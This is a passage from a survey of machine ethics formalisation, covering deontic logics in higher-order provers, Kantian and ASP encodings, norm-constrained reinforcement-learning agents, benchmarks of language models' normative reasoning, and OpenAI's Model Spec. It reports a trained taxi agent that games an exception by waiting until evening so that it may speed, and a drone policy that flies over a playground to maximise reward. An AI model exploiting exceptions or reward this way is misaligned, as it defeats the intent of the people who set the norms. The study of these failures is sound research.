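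- Layer 2 is a moral or legal theory stated in that logic.
- Layer 3 is an application, such as a component that checks the actions a smart home's software proposes before the home carries them out.

First-order logic, the kind in most textbooks, can express claims about all patients. Higher-order logic (HOL) can also express claims about all properties of patients, and its functions can take other functions as input. But no procedure can settle every question in HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often doesn't matter in practice, because HOL provers pass simpler subproblems to specialised tools.

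Building a new prover for each deontic logic would take a lot of expert work. With LogiKEy, a researcher only has to define the logic, which takes about 30 lines for Åqvist's system E.

### One norm in higher-order logic

Consider the norm that the clinic's agent ought to notify the patient if it discloses a record, O(n/d). In HOL, a sentence such as d becomes a property of possible worlds, which some worlds have and others lack. Let R(v, y) mean that world v is at least as good as world y. The definition for system E then spells out the best-worlds rule:

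- O(q/p) means ∀v ((p(v) ∧ ∀y (p(y) → R(v, y))) → q(v))

For the clinic's norm, this means that any world with a disclosure that is at least as good as every other world with a disclosure also contains a notice. In the clinic's ranking of four worlds, only the reported breach meets the condition, and it contains a notice, so the norm is true. The translation has no special symbol for "ought", so any HOL prover can work with it. A theorem establishes that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

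### A consistency check and its limits

Researchers who test encoded norms in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL rely mainly on two of its tools. Sledgehammer sends a claim to several theorem provers, and Nitpick searches for small models that make a set of sentences true or a claim false. Benzmüller and colleagues used both on their data-protection example, in which somebody has processed Peter's data unlawfully and SDL yields an obligation to kill Mary. When they switched to system E, Nitpick found a model of the example and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary, and the provers ran out of time without deriving a contradiction.

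The switch from SDL changed layer 1 but not the vocabulary or the facts. The norms had to change a little, because the SDL version used material conditionals and the new version uses O(q/p). So a designer can't always replace the logic without also changing the theory above it.

The law requires the data to be erased after unlawful processing. The new version also fails to derive this duty from the breach, because factual detachment is invalid in system E. It does derive an unconditional duty not to erase the data, because the best worlds overall contain only lawful processing. The encoding is consistent, but software that acted on its unconditional obligations would keep data that the law requires it to erase.

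Consistency is a weak test in system E for another reason. Suppose the clinic encodes two duties for a doctor, to warn a patient's partner and not to warn the partner. System E allows rankings in which no world is best, and in such a model both duties are true, along with every other obligation. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, found that three worlds are enough for a model with conflicting duties. They also used Isabelle/HOL to prove that such a conflict makes everything obligatory under the best-worlds rule, and to refute this for Lewis's comparison rule. A consistency check alone will miss the problem, but checking whether an irrelevant act, such as killing Mary or selling the record, is obligatory will reveal it.

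Another choice at layer 1 is whether a best world must be at least as good as every world, including itself, or must only have no world better than it. Nitpick found a one-world model in which these two definitions differ, which is possible because system E doesn't require a world to be at least as good as itself.

### Gewirth's argument and the European AI Act

The most ambitious moral theory among LogiKEy's case studies is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires. In his view, they must therefore claim a right to both and grant the same right to every other agent. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in a conditional deontic logic by Carmo and Jones, combined with a logic for words like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker.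 They used the provers to find and repair some minor flaws, then verified in Isabelle/HOL that the conclusion follows from their premises.

Philosophers have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, and the proof doesn't settle the dispute. One step derives that I ought to have freedom and well-being if I consider them a necessary good. That step relies on axioms that the encoders wrote about goodness and how it relates to obligation. Someone who thinks that valuing something never creates an obligation can reject those axioms and still accept that the proof is valid.

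Anyone encoding legislation has to decide what the text means. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, encoded some of the Act's prohibitions and contrary-to-duty obligations in Carmo and Jones's logic. In one example, a provider's high-risk AI system ought to comply with the Act, and if it doesn't, the provider ought to inform the authorities. Nitpick found a model, and a prover derived the duty to inform from a system's noncompliance. Lawniczak wrote the duty to inform as a material conditional whose consequent is an unconditional obligation, so it follows by modus ponens.

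To give the example the same form as Chisholm's puzzle, the encoding adds a norm, described as implicit, that a provider whose system complies ought not to inform the authorities. Lawniczak acknowledges that such norms might be better read as "need not" than as "must not". A provider who reported a compliant system out of caution would break the norm only if it means "must not". The Act also requires corrective action when a provider considers a system non-compliant or has reason to, whereas the encoded duty to inform depends only on whether the system complies. Experiments have not yet covered beliefs, time, exceptions or matters of degree.

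Some of the Act's duties apply to particular agents, such as importers, so Lawniczak also tried van Berkel and Lyon's stit logic. The provers confirmed most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because every model is infinite. Someone encoding a law may therefore avoid the logic that suits it best because the tools can't handle that logic. The logic they use instead has its own principles about obligation, which nobody chose for moral reasons.

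### A prover for Kant's test

Ranking worlds by Kant's theory requires already knowing which acts fail the universal-law test. Two projects have tried to determine this with a theorem prover. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the test as an axiom to LogiKEy's version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim here consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money." Singh follows Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it.

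Nitpick confirmed that the axiom didn't already follow from the base logic and that adding it caused no contradiction, provided the axiom is restricted to maxims whose circumstance doesn't already include the act or the goal. Without this restriction, a maxim such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" would make the system inconsistent. Singh found no discussion of the restriction in the literature on Kant.

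The system proves that lying is wrong but joking is permissible. It defines a lie as a deliberate falsehood told for a goal that requires somebody to believe it, and assumes that nobody would believe a statement if everyone uttered it falsely. A joke doesn't need to be believed, so it still works when everyone tells it.

The system also permits lying to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding. The proof uses Korsgaard's assumption that the murderer conceals the plan to kill, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. If the murderer announces the plan, Korsgaard thinks one should refuse to answer. The verdict therefore depends on how the encoder describes the visit. The encoder can also tailor a maxim until it passes. For example, a maxim of lying for money whenever one is called John Doe passes because few people meet its condition. Singh has no formal way to exclude such irrelevant circumstances.

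### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid this kind of tailoring. In the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a maxim has the form For(act, purpose). Its universal law is that everyone with a purpose of that kind performs an act of that kind. A maxim is permissible if an agent can will both it and its universal law without contradiction. Each of the three worked cases adds a few facts about the world.

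In the first, Karli wants money to travel and considers making Jan a false promise to repay it. The proof that this is wrong goes as follows:

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. Somebody else wants travel money, so there are false promises.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli wills a world in which her promise doesn't bring in the money.
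4. In willing her own maxim, Karli also wills that the promise does bring in the money, which is a contradiction.

The fact in step 2 is too strong because it makes a single false promise enough to end belief in all promises. Karli's promise would then defeat itself even if nobody else made a false one. The contradiction therefore follows without the universal law, so this case doesn't really test Kant's idea. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

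The universal law does matter in the second case, where Karli considers murdering a rival candidate to get and keep a job. Someone else wants to be hired over Karli, so under the universal law that person murders her, and she can't keep the job. But a similar argument might condemn innocent competition, such as preparing for an interview in order to beat the other candidates. If preparing gives a candidate an advantage only when the others don't prepare, it would also defeat its own purpose if everyone did it.

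In the third case, Karli makes time for leisure by never helping anyone. If everyone did this, nobody would help her, and she would die, because Olson assumes that people need help to stay alive. But an agent must be alive to will anything, and from this contradiction Olson derives a duty to help somebody sometimes. Taken literally, though, the formula states a duty to help somebody in order to have leisure time, which is almost certainly not what Kant meant.

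The logic improves on Singh's system in two ways. Singh counts a maxim as effective only if its goal is achieved when the agent adopts the maxim and would not be achieved otherwise, so a maxim is ineffective whenever its goal was going to be achieved anyway. Olson instead requires the act to cause the goal. The new logic also distinguishes contradictions about the maxim's own purpose, which yield strict duties such as not to murder, from contradictions about what any agent needs, which yield looser duties such as to help sometimes.

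Both systems start from facts that somebody has to supply. If the person encoding them leaves out the fact that false promises undermine trust, the system finds no contradiction and classifies the false promise as permissible. The result also depends on how the act is described. Olson admits that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder and might pass the test. The clinic's agent could pass with "I send a file to help research" and fail with "I break a patient's confidence to help research". Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, as Olson concedes, so the logic reduces the moral input but doesn't remove it.

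### Norms as constraints

Answer set programming (ASP) is a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy given rules and constraints. These sets can serve as possible worlds. ASP has two kinds of negation, one for "p is known to be false" and one for "nothing establishes p". *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* uses both to turn obligations into constraints. The duty to do p becomes a constraint that rejects every world in which nothing establishes p. Constraints never add facts, so the program doesn't conclude that people do what they ought to do.

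To allow for violations, the encoder can write a constraint that lapses under certain conditions. The clinic's policy then becomes three constraints:

1. Reject a world with a disclosure, unless something else establishes the disclosure.
2. Reject a world with a disclosure and no notice.
3. Reject a world with a notice and no disclosure.

If the agent has disclosed the record, the first constraint lapses and the only world left is one in which the agent notifies the patient, so the agent must do so. This solves Chisholm's puzzle for an agent that has already broken the rule, but it helps less when the agent is still deciding. If the solver may assume either disclosure or no disclosure, it accepts both the world without disclosure and the world with disclosure and notification, and it doesn't rank the first above the second. The ban on disclosure then has no effect on the decision. The paper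 cites a rival encoding, by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, that ranks worlds with soft constraints. Such constraints could rank the world without disclosure first, but someone would have to decide how much each norm counts.

The encoder must also decide what cancels each norm. In a longer example, a borrower ought to return a car by noon. If the borrower is late because of illness, the program accepts the case and reports that the borrower failed to return the car by noon. If the borrower is late without a listed excuse, no acceptable world exists, so the program can't describe what happened.

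The encoding treats other puzzles similarly. Sartre's student, who ought to join the Free French and also to stay with his mother, gets two acceptable worlds because each duty cancels the other. Someone who owes ten dollars and has gambled everything away no longer has to pay. These answers are reasonable, but each depends on a disputed moral view. People who believe in moral dilemmas think the student still has both duties, and many people think the gambler still owes the money. The paper proves that axiom D holds in its encoding, so plain constraints for the doctor's two duties leave no acceptable world.

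The encoding also translates O(p → q) and p → Oq into the same code, although the choice between them caused much of the trouble with Chisholm's puzzle in SDL. The paper explains that p is evaluated in different worlds in the two formulas, but the code doesn't record this.

### Two lies under five theories

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses ASP to compare moral theories on a single story. In Sartre's *The Wall*, Falangist soldiers question a prisoner called Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. In the paper's simplified version, Pablo first says "Madrid" and later "the cemetery". He means both as lies, but the second happens to be true, and the soldiers kill Ramon.

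The program stores Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts. A shared set of causal rules works out what Pablo expects to follow from each answer and what would actually follow. Each killing has a value of −4 and each other harm a value of −3. Five sets of moral rules then judge the two lies:

| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological: never lie or enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
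| Mixed: don't lie, except to people with no right to the truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Mixed: don't lie, unless the truth would have worse results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consequentialist, by expected results | Permitted if Pablo then tries to escape | Forbidden |
| Consequentialist, by actual results | Permitted | Forbidden |

The mixed theories come from Benjamin Constant's dispute with Kant about lying to a murderer, and they also forbid Pablo from saying anything he expects to lead to a killing. They give the same verdict on each lie, but for different reasons. To get different verdicts, Icard and colleagues replaced the soldiers with a friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon, and deleted the fact that the questioner is a murderer. The first mixed theory then forbids Pablo from saying "the cemetery", because the friend still has a right to the truth. The second permits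 it, because Pablo expects the truth to get Ramon killed.

The result depends on what counts as a murderer. One could equally say that a friend who intends to kill Ramon has lost the right to the truth, and then the two theories would still agree. Running the program can't settle this, because the encoder decides whether to include that fact.

In another variant, they added the fact that the soldiers would find "Madrid" credible. This affects the theory that judges by actual results, because Pablo can now escape while the soldiers search Madrid, so that lie harms nobody. They present the variant as the point where expected utility separates from the mixed theories, but expected utility already favoured "Madrid" before the change, because it depends only on Pablo's beliefs and he already thought the soldiers would believe him.

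The list of options can matter as much as the facts. If Pablo has to name a place, he faces a dilemma under the deontological theory, because he must either lie or say something he expects will get Ramon killed. The full program also lets him stay silent, which breaks neither rule, although the soldiers will harm him for it. The values matter too, since the program adds them up and so ranks harming two people (−6) as worse than killing one (−4).

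The program also treats anything missing from Pablo's beliefs as something he believes to be false, so a speaker who guesses counts as a liar. If the clinic's agent said that a patient had no allergies without knowing either way, the program would give the same verdict as if the agent had known about an allergy.

### Many theories in one host

HOL is neutral between moral theories. It can host SDL, which rules out conflicts between duties, as easily as a logic that allows them. But an agent has to run on a particular logic and set of norms, and these can favour one theory. The clinic could use HOL's flexibility to test its conclusions by encoding its policy in several logics, asking the same question in each, and marking every answer that changes. If the duty to notify followed in every logic, it wouldn't depend on the logical laws that differ between them.

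This test doesn't detect a bias that all the versions share, such as a vocabulary that cannot express an agent's purpose. Olson's test could not run at all on a description written in that vocabulary. Icard and colleagues mention a similar case from the philosopher G. E. Moore, for whom knowledge is valuable in itself, so a lie can have some negative value even if it harms nobody. Icard and colleagues leave this value out because it is negligible beside a matter of life and death. To include it, they would have to add events in which somebody acquires a false belief, not just change the values of killing and harm, because the program has no event to which it could attach the negative value of a harmless lie.

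## Applying formal norms to learning agents and language models

Provers such as those behind LogiKEy can show what a code permits, but few current AI systems choose their actions by proving theorems, and most learn how to act instead. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, to earn as much reward as possible. The reward is based on the agent's task and need not reflect any norm.

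An agent can pick up norms from examples, as a self-driving car might learn to stop at stop signs by imitating drivers. But Shea-Blymyer (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* that designers then have difficulty enforcing a particular norm or predicting how new training data will change it. Designers can instead write the norm as a formula and check the learned policy against it.

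### Checking what a policy guarantees

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied formal norms to learning agents using a version of Horty's stit logic that replaces dominance with expected value. The value of a history is the total reward the agent earns along it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent ought to see to a result if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees it. The result can include a probability, as in "the agent reaches the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7".

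Their program checks an obligation in three steps:

1. Compute the policy that maximises expected reward.
2. Delete every action that this policy doesn't take.
3. Use Storm, an existing tool for verifying probabilistic systems, to test whether the formula holds in what remains.

If several policies tie, the program picks one, although the definition requires all of them to guarantee the result. The method can handle fairly large models. Checking an obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds in a model of a cart balancing a pole, which had 50,000 states and over three million transitions.

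The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It moves in the direction it chooses only 70 per cent of the time. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground.

The playground does not affect the reward, and the policy that maximises the reward almost never avoids the playground. Under this definition of obligation, the drone therefore ought to see to it that it very probably flies over the playground, which is an odd result. So the check tests whether the reward agrees with a norm. This is useful to a designer, who still has to decide whether the reward or the norm is wrong.

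### What the playground norm costs

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took as given the norm that the drone must avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. They started from the policy that maximises reward and adjusted its action probabilities in small steps.

| Method | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | Near 0 | 142 |
| Increase reward and compliance together | Almost 1 | Just under 110 |
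| Increase compliance up to 0.75, then reward | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The norm therefore reduced the reward by about 15 per cent at the required level of compliance, and by more at the higher level. The last method earned more than the second because it broke the norm as often as the threshold allowed, with the drone crossing the playground on about a quarter of its flights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should reflect the risk that the people affected are willing to accept.

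They also tried an exception that allows the drone to cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint where its cargo is inspected. Their formula requires that if the probability of crossing is at least 0.75, the probability of visiting the checkpoint is at least 0.9. The formula is weaker than the English rule because it applies to the policy as a whole, not to each flight. A drone that crossed the playground on 70 per cent of its flights and never visited the checkpoint would satisfy it.

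In practice they compared a policy that avoids the playground with one that visits the checkpoint. The first earned just under 120 and the second less than 40. The second did badly because the drone's policy depends only on where the drone is, not on whether the inspection has happened, so the drone can't switch to a faster route after the inspection.

None of these methods is certain to find the best compliant policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a method that starts with a compliant policy and changes the action in one state at a time. It accepts a change only if the change increases the reward and keeps the probability of compliance high enough. Makarova and Abbas prove that the method ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change can improve, but reaching a better policy may require two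 changes at once. In a world with six states, where a robot had to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without passing through a hazard, the method got stuck on an inferior policy. When they added random changes, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### A norm that no ordinary reward expresses

Putting the norm into the reward would be simpler, for instance by subtracting points for every visit to the playground. This works for many norms but not for all. Suppose the clinic's agent has to contact two patients in turn about the same kind of test result, and must either phone both or email both. The reward approach fails here because, when the agent gets to the second patient, its description of the situation doesn't include how it contacted the first.

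An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Let p₁ and e₁ be the rewards for phoning and emailing the first patient, and p₂ and e₂ the rewards for the second. To make both fair policies optimal, the designer needs p₁ + p₂ and e₁ + e₂ to equal the highest possible total, M. But the totals for the two unfair policies, p₁ + e₂ and e₁ + p₂, add up to 2M. Since neither can exceed M, both equal M, and treating the patients differently is optimal too. The designer could make phoning both patients the only optimal policy, but the norm doesn't favor phoning over emailing.

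In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action, or on the step the agent has just taken. They proved this for three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate extended such results to most tasks with several objectives or a particular attitude to risk, and to "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a norm that the agent must always be able to undo its last change is modal.

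More memory often solves the problem. If the agent's state records how it contacted the first patient, the designer can penalise a mismatch. Researchers have also developed "reward machines", which track relevant past events and adjust the reward accordingly. But Makarova and Abbas warn that some norms might require unlimited memory. They cite a proof that Markov rewards can't capture all requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for saying that something happens always, eventually or until something else does. They suspect the same is true of their own probabilistic language, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

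If they are right, the stit approach also has a philosophical problem. It derives duties from the values of histories. If those values can't be built up from rewards for single steps, someone has to assign them another way, and the obvious way is to write a formula that separates good histories from bad ones. But that formula would already state the norm that the values were supposed to explain. Van Berkel and Lyon's models without values avoid this circularity.

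### Supervisors that filter actions

A supervisor restricts what the agent may do without changing its reward. At each step it works out which actions the norms permit, and the agent chooses the permitted action that it expects to earn the most reward. Emery Neufeld and colleagues built such a supervisor for the arcade game Pac-Man, where eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. In the "vegan" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. As *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) explains, the supervisor encodes this ban in defeasible deontic logic and uses a theorem prover to check compliance. Pac-Man could still eat a ghost in some situations.

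*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) derives the same ban from a more abstract norm. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person isn't benevolent, and a further rule counts the ghost as a person. The resulting behaviour is the same, but a designer can change who counts as a person without rewriting the duty.

A filter, or "shield", that blocks an agent's forbidden moves during training doesn't teach the agent the norm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained shielded agents in 24 random grids containing coins worth 5 points each, which the agents had to avoid with probability above 0.75. Agents that learned only from the reward would have complied less than 20 per cent of the time without the shield. When training also aimed at compliance, average compliance rose but levelled off below 70 per cent.

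Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, raises two further objections. An action that is legal now may make a violation unavoidable later. And if no legal action is left, the agent has never learned which illegal action leads to the least trouble. Neufeld's later design deals with both by having the agent learn two estimates for every action, one of future reward and one of future violations. In the simplest version, the agent keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

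The choice between the two designs is partly moral. If agent A can prevent five leaks of its own tonight only by leaking one record now, a filter blocks the leak, whereas an agent that minimises expected violations leaks the record. Alcaraz treats the filter's result as a defect, but those who think A must not leak would call it correct.

### The taxi that waited until evening

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, combines the two estimates with a debate between stakeholders about whether a norm applies. In the example, an autonomous taxi answers to a taxi company and to law enforcement, and three norms apply:

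- Don't drive on the pavement.
- Don't speed. Being late is an excuse, but not in a city.
- Don't stop on the road. Being a taxi is an excuse, but not if the taxi is off duty or there is parking nearby.

Each stakeholder contributes arguments, and a norm is in force unless an argument against it survives the replies. If the taxi breaks a norm that is in force, it receives a violation signal along with its reward. Suppose a customer is waiting by the road in a city, close to a car park:

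| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h, which is the most rewarding of the two legal actions.

Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a grid of 100 squares. In the first version, the trained taxi earned 77 points without committing a violation, out of a possible 79 for a compliant taxi. In the second version, which removed the penalty for waiting before a pick-up, it earned the maximum of 140.5. Every taxi in the comparison followed norms, so these figures don't show how much the norms reduced earnings. The set-up does show one loss, since picking up a passenger at the parking spot earns 5 points less than doing so on the road.

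The taxi in the second version had a perfect score, but it had learned to exploit an exception. A taxi that has a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed, so the taxi waited for the evening instead of fetching its passenger at once. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". The taxi broke no rule, but surely nobody who lets late drivers speed wants them to become late on purpose.

The missing norm happens to follow in System G, where a ban on speeding and a permission to speed when late together imply that the taxi ought not to be late. But the clinic has no duty to prevent court orders, so designers need to decide for each exception whether the agent may bring about the condition that triggers it.

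Alcaraz also tried a less strict taxi that could choose actions with slightly more expected violations than the minimum. With a tolerance of one violation, it took a short cut across the pavement. The signal counts every violation equally, so a designer who wants to tolerate a little speeding must weight violations by severity to keep the taxi off the pavement.

### How language models reason about "ought"

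Language models mostly receive their norms in prose, so it matters how they interpret words like "must" and "may". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024. For each of 640 problems with one premise and 480 with two, the models had to decide whether the conclusion followed. Some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it and some used invented words.

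GPT-4o, the best of the five models, got 84 per cent of the one-premise problems right without examples and 97 per cent after seeing one solved example of each pattern. On the two-premise problems it scored 78 and 92 per cent. It got 94 per cent of the one-premise problems right when they agreed with common sense, but only 72 per cent when they contradicted it. Models also had trouble with negation. From "first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student", they often inferred that Mia need not submit any, although another rule might require her to.

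In the strangest result, GPT-4o without examples accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57 per cent of the time, but always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording partly explains this. One problem had the premise "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion "You can choose to take care of your health", which GPT-4o rejected because a choice implies that one may also decline. That seems a fair reading of the English, so the benchmark probably overstates this inconsistency.

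The answer key also assumes a particular deontic logic, as any measure of a model's accuracy in normative reasoning must. The step from "obligatory" to "permitted" is axiom D, so someone who believes in moral dilemmas would be marked wrong for rejecting it. The key lists Alf Ross's inference, from "you must pay your taxes" to "you must pay your taxes or evade them", as invalid, although it is valid in SDL and every ranking system. GPT-4o matched the key on this pattern 40 per cent of the time without examples and 100 per cent of the time with them.

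### The influence of the word "must"

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 everyday sentences that express no real duty and asked models whether each was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2 per cent of them as deontic. When the researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", the figure rose to 98 per cent. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the added words raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

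The question makes this result hard to interpret. Linguists would call "You should take an umbrella" deontic because it contains a deontic word, even if nobody has a duty to take one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Several other models still answered yes more often when the words were present, so those models do have the bias.

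They also wrote 110 stories in which somebody can't fulfil an obligation, and asked whether the person still had to comply. The added words made little difference here. Prompts with four solved examples and a request for reasons also reduced the bias. Across six models, the share of everyday sentences judged deontic fell from 88 to 28 per cent, while the share of sentences about real duties judged deontic stayed at 95 per cent.

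Language models also use words of obligation less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that people giving advice used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them 13 to 34 times. If a clinic has a model redraft its rules, somebody should check that each "must" is still there.

### Results from 2026

More recent tests measure whether models can apply long rulebooks. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about US taxes, housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. Models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a program in the logic language Prolog, which computed the answer. On a selection of 35 hard tax calculations, the best score was 44 per cent.

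Writing programs improved the model's scores in some areas and lowered them in others. After seeing examples, OpenAI's o3 scored 91 per cent on hard baggage questions when it wrote programs, against 38 per cent when it answered directly. On the hard tax questions, writing programs lowered its score from 34 to 15 per cent. Many of the faulty programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer, so a formal translation of a rule doesn't guarantee that the model has understood it.

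Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, gave models the same hard questions with tools to search the statute and do calculations. GPT-5.2 improved from 30 to 60 per cent on the tax questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36 to 54 per cent. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34 to 11 per cent. The GPT models ran with their reasoning turned off. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do much better.

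Results from smaller tests are similarly uneven. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked open models which of four cards to turn over to check whether anyone has broken a rule. For "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", the correct cards are the sunny day and the guard who left. Three of nine models chose correctly in this sample problem, and three chose the sunny day and the guard unlocking the door, which match the words of the rule. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested whether models follow a community's conventions, such as a required opening or a fixed number of sentences. Even frontier-level models did poorly overall, and results varied considerably with the type of norm.

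### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also write norms for a model's general behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec is a prose document that names no moral theory. It lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Deontic logic helps to identify several choices in the Model Spec.

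Models are to serve what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight. The boundaries therefore work like a supervisor's filter, removing options before the model compares the rest. Faithfulness is the foundational value, but that label doesn't specify how much harm would justify departing from it.

The second is about where obligations come from. On Hilpinen's account, a director creates a norm by signing it. The Model Spec instead treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value, which other evidence can outweigh. If a user tells a model to delete "the old files" and the folder contains the only copy of a thesis, the model has reason to ask before deleting anything.

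"Harm minimisation" is a third choice, at least if taken literally. It favours leaking one record to prevent five leaks, unless one of the boundaries forbids this, and it does not specify a decision rule for uncertain harms.

OpenAI wants its more capable models to use judgment in cases that no instruction covers, and it is exploring training methods that teach them why the principles matter. When a hospital asks the clinic's agent about an unconscious patient's allergies, such a model might conclude that the confidentiality rule wasn't written for emergencies. But an auditor can't derive the model's answer from the document in advance, as they could with a list of norms and a theorem prover.
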